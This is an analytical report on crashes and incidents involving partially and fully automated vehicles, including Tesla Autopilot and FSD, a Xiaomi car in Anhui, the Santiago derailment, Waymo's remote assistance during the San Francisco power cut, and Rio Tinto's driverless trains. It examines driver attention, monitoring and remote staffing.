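| 60 seconds to 6 seconds | The car detects his hands for a total of 34 seconds |
| About 6 seconds | The car starts to steer left, out of its lane |
| About 4 seconds | It is no longer following another vehicle |
| 3 seconds to impact | It speeds up from 62 mph towards its set speed of 75 mph |

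The car gave no collision warning, and neither the car nor the driver braked. The NTSB concluded that a game on his phone had probably distracted him. He had told his family that Autopilot had steered towards the same barrier before, so he knew about this weakness. Long stretches without trouble may have persuaded him that he could look away for a moment, but nobody can confirm this.

An attentive driver would have had nearly six seconds to correct the steering. In experiments that required an urgent response, drivers using Level 2 automation took 1.62 seconds on average to respond, so most people watching the road could probably have kept the car in its lane. Autopilot detected the driver's hands on the wheel for more than half of the minute before the crash, but this check did little to ensure that he was watching the road.

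The NTSB concluded that the limits of Autopilot's steering, together with the driver's distraction and overreliance on the system, probably caused the crash. It also criticised Tesla for monitoring drivers ineffectively and the state for not repairing the barrier's crash cushion after another collision 11 days earlier. Tesla settled the family's lawsuit in April 2024, just before the trial, so no court ruled on who was responsible.

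### The Xiaomi crash in Anhui, 2025

A crash in the Chinese province of Anhui left the driver much less time. On the night of 29 March 2025, three university students died when a Xiaomi SU7 electric car hit a concrete barrier at roadworks on a motorway. Workers had closed the car's side of the road and diverted traffic onto the opposite carriageway. Xiaomi published this timeline from the car's data:

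- At 22:27:17 the driver switched on navigation-assisted driving, a Level 2 function, at 116 km/h.
- At 22:28:17 the car gave a mild distraction warning.
- At 22:36:48 it warned the driver to hold the steering wheel.
- At 22:44:24 it warned of an obstacle ahead and began to slow down.
- At 22:44:25 the driver took over, steering and pressing the brake.
- Between 22:44:26 and 22:44:28 the car hit the barrier. Its last recorded speed was about 97 km/h.

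The driver had between two and four seconds from the warning to the impact. A car braking from 116 km/h at 7 metres per second squared needs as much road to stop as it would cover in 2.3 seconds at its original speed. She therefore couldn't have stopped in time with two seconds' warning, however fast she reacted, and with four seconds she would have had to brake fully within 1.7 seconds. She responded in about one second, faster than average, but pressed the brake pedal less than 40% of the way.

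The car had followed the road by itself for 17 minutes, and it didn't warn the driver of the roadworks until it had almost reached them. A driver watching closely might have seen the closure earlier and avoided the crash, but the late warning shows that a Level 2 driver can't rely on the car to alert him when he needs to take over. Xiaomi also said that the car's emergency braking didn't respond to obstacles such as cones and water-filled barriers.

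The manufacturer supplied the timeline, which covers what the car recorded but not where the driver was looking. In April 2025, Chinese authorities told carmakers to stop exaggerating what their driver assistance could do. In September, Xiaomi recalled nearly 117,000 SU7s to update the software. The Chinese market regulator said the driver assistance might not recognise, warn of or handle some extreme situations well enough.

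### Santiago de Compostela, 2013

A driver can also lack protection when he is controlling the vehicle himself. On 24 July 2013, a Spanish passenger train approached Santiago de Compostela at about 200 km/h on a new high-speed line. It derailed at 179 km/h on the bend at Angrois, where the limit drops to 80 km/h, killing 80 people.

The problem was a gap in protection rather than a failure of automatic train operation (ATO), since a person was driving. Most of the new line had the European Train Control System, a form of automatic train protection (ATP) that supervises speed continuously, but this coverage ended a few kilometres before the bend. The operator, Renfe, had also switched off the train's own equipment for the system the year before, after it caused faults. The train was using an older Spanish system, ASFA, that checked it only at particular points, and none of those checks enforced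 the slowdown for the bend.

The driver had to remember where to brake. Shortly before the bend, the conductor telephoned him about a passenger's stop, and they spoke for about 100 seconds. At 200 km/h, a train covers 5.6 km in that time. Slowing to 80 km/h takes about 1.3 km at a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, so the call could have covered the whole stretch in which he should have started braking. He braked only seconds before the derailment.

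He was distracted by a work call from a colleague rather than by a game. He also had reason to expect that he would remember the bend, because he made the trip regularly. A railway manager had warned in 2011 that the abrupt drop in speed was dangerous and depended on the driver alone.

Spain's accident investigators blamed excessive speed and the driver's inattention. The European Union Agency for Railways later criticised the investigation for lacking independence and not examining the underlying causes. In July 2024 a criminal court in Santiago convicted both the driver and the former safety director of Adif, which owns the track. It held the driver responsible for forgetting a known hazard, and the director for relying on the driver's memory to avoid it. Each was sentenced to two and a half years in prison, and both could appeal.

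### The Autopilot recall and the inquiries into FSD

In August 2021 the American regulator NHTSA began to investigate 11 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot had hit vehicles at emergency scenes. It eventually reviewed 956 crashes. The Washington Times (2024) quotes NHTSA's conclusion that there was a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. NHTSA considered misuse foreseeable, so it didn't blame the crashes on the drivers' inattention alone.

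Tesla disagreed with the analysis but recalled 2,031,220 cars in December 2023 for a software update. The update made warnings more prominent and could suspend Autopilot's steering for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. By January 2026 Tesla had installed it on 98.8% of the cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

Nearly every recalled Tesla received the Autopilot update, but in April 2024 NHTSA opened a query into whether it worked, after at least 20 crashes involving updated cars. Those crashes alone can't show whether the update reduced the crash rate. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that testers who covered the cabin camera found no difference between the old and updated software in when warnings began.

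The regulator has since opened two inquiries into FSD. The table gives their status as reported in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

| Inquiry | Opened | Vehicles | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot at emergency scenes | August 2021 | 765,000 at first | Closed in April 2024, after the recall |
| Whether the recall worked | April 2024 | 2.03 million | No outcome listed |
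| FSD in poor visibility | October 2024 | 2.4 million, later 3.2 million | Engineering analysis since March 2026 |
| FSD and traffic laws | October 2025 | 2.88 million | No outcome listed |

The visibility inquiry concerns nine crashes, one of them fatal. FSD relies on cameras, and software is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust has obscured their view and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concludes that in the crashes it reviewed, this software missed the problem or did not alert the driver until immediately before the impact. Tesla estimated that a later update might have affected three of the nine. NHTSA also believes that such crashes may have been under-reported because of gaps in Tesla's data.

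In its July letter, NHTSA suggested that the drivers might not have known that FSD was struggling or that they had to intervene. If so, describing them only as careless would be misleading. Supervision depends on the driver seeing the hazard independently, but fog can hide it from both the driver and the cameras.

An engineering analysis is the step before NHTSA can seek a recall (Chakraborty, 2026, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*). The inquiry into traffic violations began with more than 50 reports and also covers the approach to railway crossings.

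Courts have begun to divide the blame as well. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal 2019 crash involving Autopilot and ordered it to pay about $243 million. A federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. The driver was reaching for his dropped phone with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. Most of the award was punitive damages, so its size is a poor measure of how the jury divided responsibility.

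A Texas crash in 2026 shows why investigators need the car's records. A Tesla hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver told deputies he had been using automated driving assistance (TechSpot, *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home*, 2026). The NTSB then found that he had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*).

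On 13 October 2026, a Tesla in Fairfield, California, drove through a motorway closure marked with cones and flares and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators hadn't confirmed that FSD was active.

### Removing the driver or enforcing attention

Suppose that a supervised car makes *f* dangerous errors per million miles, and that its driver fails to correct a fraction *m* of them. The resulting crash rate is

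*f* × *m*

If the software makes 100 errors per million miles and the driver misses 2% of them, there are two crashes. If better software makes only 10 errors but the driver relaxes and misses 20%, there are still two. Better software reduces crashes only if the driver's miss rate rises by a smaller factor than the errors fall. These numbers are invented, but the IIHS studies of Volvo and Tesla drivers suggest that the miss rate can rise as drivers use the system.

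One response is to skip the middle levels of automation and sell or operate only cars that need no supervision. Around 2013, Google let employees try a motorway system, and its cameras filmed them doing their make-up, using their phones and, in one case, sleeping. The project, which later became Waymo, dropped the system and concentrated on cars without a driver. Waymo's low crash rates on city streets show that this approach can work, at least where the company has prepared for it.

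But removing the driver doesn't remove the machine's errors. Waymo's cars have also driven into closed roadworks, so Waymo had to stop driverless trips on Californian freeways. If Tesla removed the driver from a car that can't see in fog, nobody would be left to correct it. The policy also can't cover development, because companies normally test a new system with someone supervising, as Uber did in Tempe. And it offers little to people who drive where no driverless service operates. Nebot and Berrio Perez estimate that Waymo's equipment costs about ten times as much per car as a comparable Tesla's, which makes driverless services like Waymo's harder to expand.

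The alternative is to keep the driver and make sure he pays attention. Better monitoring might well have saved the driver at Mountain View, who had several seconds to act. But the safeguards on most cars are still weak. Of the 14 partial automation systems that IIHS rated, *Most automaker partial automation driving systems need improvements* lists one as acceptable, two as marginal and 11 as poor. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* criticises systems that don't check whether the driver is looking at the road, or that remind him too late.

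Cameras are harder to fool than steering-wheel sensors, but Tesla's camera monitoring doesn't work in poor light or when sunglasses hide the driver's eyes, according to the company's manual, as reported by Digital Trends. A camera also can't tell whether someone looking at the road is thinking about it. In the Tesla study, strong warnings changed what drivers did with their hands without making them more attentive, so carmakers should test whether drivers notice hazards sooner, not just whether they obey the alerts.

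Some designs give the driver more to do by sharing the steering. Ford's and Nissan's systems stay on when the driver adjusts the steering within the lane, while General Motors' and Tesla's stop steering. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* argues for shared steering based on an owner survey, which is weaker evidence than crash rates.

If the driver in Anhui couldn't make out the closure before the car's warning, attention alone would probably not have been enough. The car needed to detect roadworks sooner, slow down before reaching them, or prevent the system from running there. At Santiago, Adif installed beacons before the bend within days of the derailment. The beacons make trains brake in stages while people still drive them, so neither a driverless train nor a camera watching the driver was necessary. Emergency braking has likewise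 reduced car crashes without requiring anyone to supervise a machine.

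## Remote staff and control rooms

A vehicle with no driver still depends on people in offices and control rooms, each of whom helps many vehicles. Unlike a Level 2 driver, who has to watch one vehicle for hours in case it makes a mistake, they get involved after something unusual has happened and have to understand the scene quickly from a screen.

### How remote assistance works

In February 2026 an American senator, Edward Markey, asked seven companies how people help their self-driving vehicles from a distance. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, summarises the replies. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff can advise a truck but can't steer, brake or accelerate it. Waymo's reply describes what happens to a request from one of its cars:

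1. The car meets an ambiguous situation, such as an obstacle in its lane, and sends a request. It may do this even when it could carry on alone.
2. The request goes to a free agent with the right certificate for that type of question.
3. The car stays in control and keeps working on the problem. In the vast majority of cases, it finds a solution before anyone answers.
4. Otherwise, the agent answers the question or suggests a path. The whole exchange takes a matter of seconds on average.
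5. The software checks the advice against what the sensors detect, and may follow, delay or reject it.
6. The agent returns to the pool and waits for a request from any car in the fleet.

In one of Waymo's examples, a remote agent suggested a route, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter that route. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make room and followed the suggested route back onto the road.

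In remote driving, a person steers and brakes the vehicle using live video, so network delays matter much more. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. With a 250-millisecond delay each way, a car at 25 mph would travel 5.6 metres before a remote driver's command could reach it, even if the driver reacted instantly.

Tesla told Markey's office that its staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has a tool that comes close to it. The tool lets an agent move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles. As of February, nobody had used it outside training.

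A remote agent who only gives advice can still determine what a car does. In January 2026, an agent's wrong answer led a Waymo car to pass a stopped school bus. Markey's office cites the case to question whether the companies' software ignores dangerous advice, as they say it does. It also asks whether the agent held an American driving licence, since Waymo's overseas agents need only a local one. But the agent was in Michigan, so the case isn't evidence against the overseas staff.

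### Staffing and request rates

Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is one agent for every 43 cars, but the ratio is probably out of date, because Waymo recalled about 4,500 cars in November, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). About half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in two cities in the Philippines. A senior team in the United States handles collisions and calls from the police.

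All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff intervene. Waymo argues that the number of requests for help isn't meaningful, because its cars resolve most of them alone, and says the rate per mile has fallen. It could avoid that problem by publishing only the number of requests that agents answered.

The staffing figures give only a loose upper limit on how often the cars request help. With seventy agents on duty around the clock, Waymo has 11,760 agent-hours a week. Its cars drive about 4 million miles in that time, or 340 miles per agent-hour. If every answer took 30 seconds and the agents never paused, they could answer one request for about every three miles driven. The true rate could be far lower, since Waymo needs spare staff for busy periods.

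Waymo's crash rates therefore measure its cars together with an unknown amount of human help. Zipper reports that Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, argues that a company can't support a safety claim without describing that help. Waymo replied that the German certification company TÜV SÜD had audited its remote assistance and found that it followed industry best practice. But an audit of training and procedures doesn't show how much the cars rely on their agents. The help doesn't make the low crash rates wrong, but the rates may rise when agents can't keep up with requests.

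### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But sometimes a car sent a remote agent a request to confirm that it could go, and waited for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment.

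Two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless taxis, describe what happened. Waymo (2026) submitted one, and the city's transportation agency (SFMTA) submitted the other, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

- By noon some traffic lights were out, but Waymo noticed no particular trouble at them for several hours.
- At 2:20 p.m. firefighters arrived at the substation where the power cut had begun and had to move a Waymo car that was blocking traffic.
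- At about 5 p.m. requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level, and agents took longer to answer.
- At 5:14 p.m. an ambulance set out on a call, but a stationary Waymo car blocked its way. It arrived 40 minutes late.
- At 5:43 p.m. a dispatcher phoned Waymo about a car that was blocking firefighters on their way to a fire. Ten minutes later the dispatcher was still on hold.
- At 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and sped up efforts to park its cars or return them to depots.
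- Between 6 and 8 p.m. the city received more reports of trouble with driverless cars than at any other time that day.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some because of ordinary congestion. The car eventually drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops. Waymo counted 62 cars that its own roadside staff or tow trucks had to retrieve, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Waymo knows of two cars that police or firefighters moved, while the city says emergency crews recorded at least four incidents in which they moved cars.

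A car that stands still and delays an ambulance hasn't crashed, so this kind of harm doesn't appear in Waymo's comparisons with human drivers.

Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stoppages looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Managers could have suspended the service sooner. They had also had a warning about the hotline for emergency services in June 2025, when dispatchers handling another emergency spent 38 minutes on calls to it without an effective response. But the rule that made cars wait for an answer was part of the software's design. Aurora says its trucks carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody answers them. Waymo's cars can pull over if they lose their connection, but many waited at intersections for a slow answer.

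The mobile phone network may also have contributed to the delays. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut disrupted the network, and a Waymo spokesperson quoted by LightSource said that poor local connectivity delayed some confirmations. Waymo's later filing attributes the delays to the number of requests. The cause matters because extra agents can't help a car that has no signal.

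### How a queue builds up

A small team can serve a large fleet because cars usually need help at different times. During a power cut, hundreds of cars need help with the same problem at once, so a small team is no longer enough.

Suppose 20 agents each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. On a normal day, 600 cars each need an answer once an hour. That is 10 requests a minute, which keeps the agents busy a quarter of the time. Then the traffic lights fail, and each moving car needs an answer every five minutes. The 600 cars now send 120 requests a minute, three times what the agents can handle.

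A waiting car sends no new requests, so the queue stops growing once few enough cars are still moving. At one request every five minutes, 200 moving cars produce 40 requests a minute, which the agents can just manage. The other 400 are waiting, and each waits

400 ÷ 40 = 10 minutes

Ten minutes after the lights failed, more than 300 cars would already be waiting, so managers would have little time to react. These numbers are invented, and Waymo hasn't published the real request rate, but they are useful for comparing remedies.

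| Change | Cars waiting | Wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 10 minutes |
| Cars ask half as often | 200 | 5 minutes |
| Twice as many agents | 200 | 2.5 minutes |
| Both | Hardly any | About 30 seconds |

Waymo has mainly tried to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there send fewer requests, and an alert warns staff when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly rise. Waymo also told the city's supervisors that it had improved staffing for major incidents, but wouldn't say how many people it had added.

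From July 2026, a Californian law required operators to let emergency services reach a person within 30 seconds. On the day of the power cut, one dispatcher's call to Waymo had lasted 53 minutes. A quick answer won't always clear the road. San Francisco's fire department says remote staff sometimes can't move a car, and Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that some of the stopped cars were blocking each other. Staff may then have to free them in a particular order, and a system that handles each car's request separately isn't suited to that.

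### Rio Tinto's collision in Western Australia

The mining company Rio Tinto runs driverless ore trains in the Pilbara region of Western Australia. Shortly after midnight on 13 May 2024, one of them ran into a broken-down train about 80 km from Karratha. The impact derailed 22 wagons, according to Mining Monthly's *Rio Tinto in the clear with ATSB but ONRSR still on case*.

Rio Tinto said that nobody had been near the scene and that its reviews had confirmed that its signalling, automatic driving system and procedures were safe. Trains' *Australian mining railroad reopens after autonomous train collision* (2024) cites a newspaper report that the company suspended a procedure called "on-site override" during the investigation.

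AMSJ's *Mining giant’s safety systems ‘catastrophically failed’ says industry* gives a more detailed account from the Mining and Energy Union. The union says Rio Tinto had recently introduced the override, after an earlier collision at Marandoo, to help recovery locomotives approach a disabled train safely. Controllers apparently sent the command to a loaded driverless train instead. The union also says that six workers at the broken-down train escaped moments before the impact, and that Rio Tinto hadn't asked any of them for a statement. Both sides could be right that nobody was there when the trains collided, but the union describes a much narrower escape.

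Mining Monthly reported that the Australian Transport Safety Bureau was not pursuing the accident and that the national rail safety regulator was still investigating it. The company's and the union's accounts are not independent findings.

The union doesn't put the blame on one controller, because a supervisor has to check and approve each override. It also says the command was meant for locomotives with a person driving. If so, the software could have rejected it for a train with nobody aboard. That check would be a stronger safeguard than a second person's approval, since a supervisor looking at the same screen can easily make the same mistake. Rio Tinto would have needed to anticipate the error, but sending a command to the wrong train is fairly easy to foresee.

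### Stalled trains on driverless metros

When a GoA4 metro train stalls, nobody on board can look for the fault or reassure the passengers. Controllers typically work from alarms and cameras, talk to passengers over an intercom and try to restart the train remotely. If that fails, staff travel to the train and either drive it by hand, have another train push it, or lead the passengers out along the track. Before anyone walks on the track, controllers have to stop nearby trains and cut the power to any live rail.

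UITP's members have found that passengers may also leave a stalled train by themselves. Controllers then have to stop other trains to protect them, which can strand more people. Clear announcements in the first few minutes are therefore an important part of the controllers' safety work.

A power failure can stop a whole line. Suppose 12 trains stop between stations, and four teams each need 20 minutes to empty a train. Even ignoring travel time, passengers on the last four trains would wait 40 minutes for a team to reach them. If every train had an attendant, as at GoA3, all 12 evacuations could begin as soon as the track was safe.

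### Whether human error only moves

Critics of automation often say that it moves human error elsewhere instead of removing it. The cases from San Francisco and the Pilbara partly support this. Waymo's managers kept a cautious rule after the fleet had outgrown it, and Rio Tinto's controllers reportedly sent a command to the wrong train. At Joo Koon, too, controllers unknowingly put an unprotected train in the path of an automatic one.

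But these cases don't show that automation causes as much error elsewhere as it removes. Waymo's crash figures include any crashes its remote staff helped to cause, and they are still far below the human benchmark. Waymo seems to have reduced the harm from driving errors, at least on city streets, rather than just shifting the errors to remote staff.

Like any list of incidents, these cases can't show how often remote staff make mistakes. For remote assistance, the calculation would be

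wrong actions per week = answers × share that are wrong × share of wrong answers the car follows

If remote staff gave cars 100,000 answers a week, one in 1,000 of them was wrong, and the cars followed one in ten of the wrong ones, there would be 10 wrong actions a week. With a million answers, there would be 100. The companies keep the number of answers secret, and one known case, at a school bus, isn't enough to estimate how often answers are wrong or how often cars follow the wrong ones.

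An average would also hide how the errors are distributed. A driver who misreads a dark traffic light usually affects one intersection, whereas Waymo's rule about confirmations affected cars across a third of a city. Regulators could ask companies to report both the number of wrong answers each week and the largest number of vehicles waiting for help at once.
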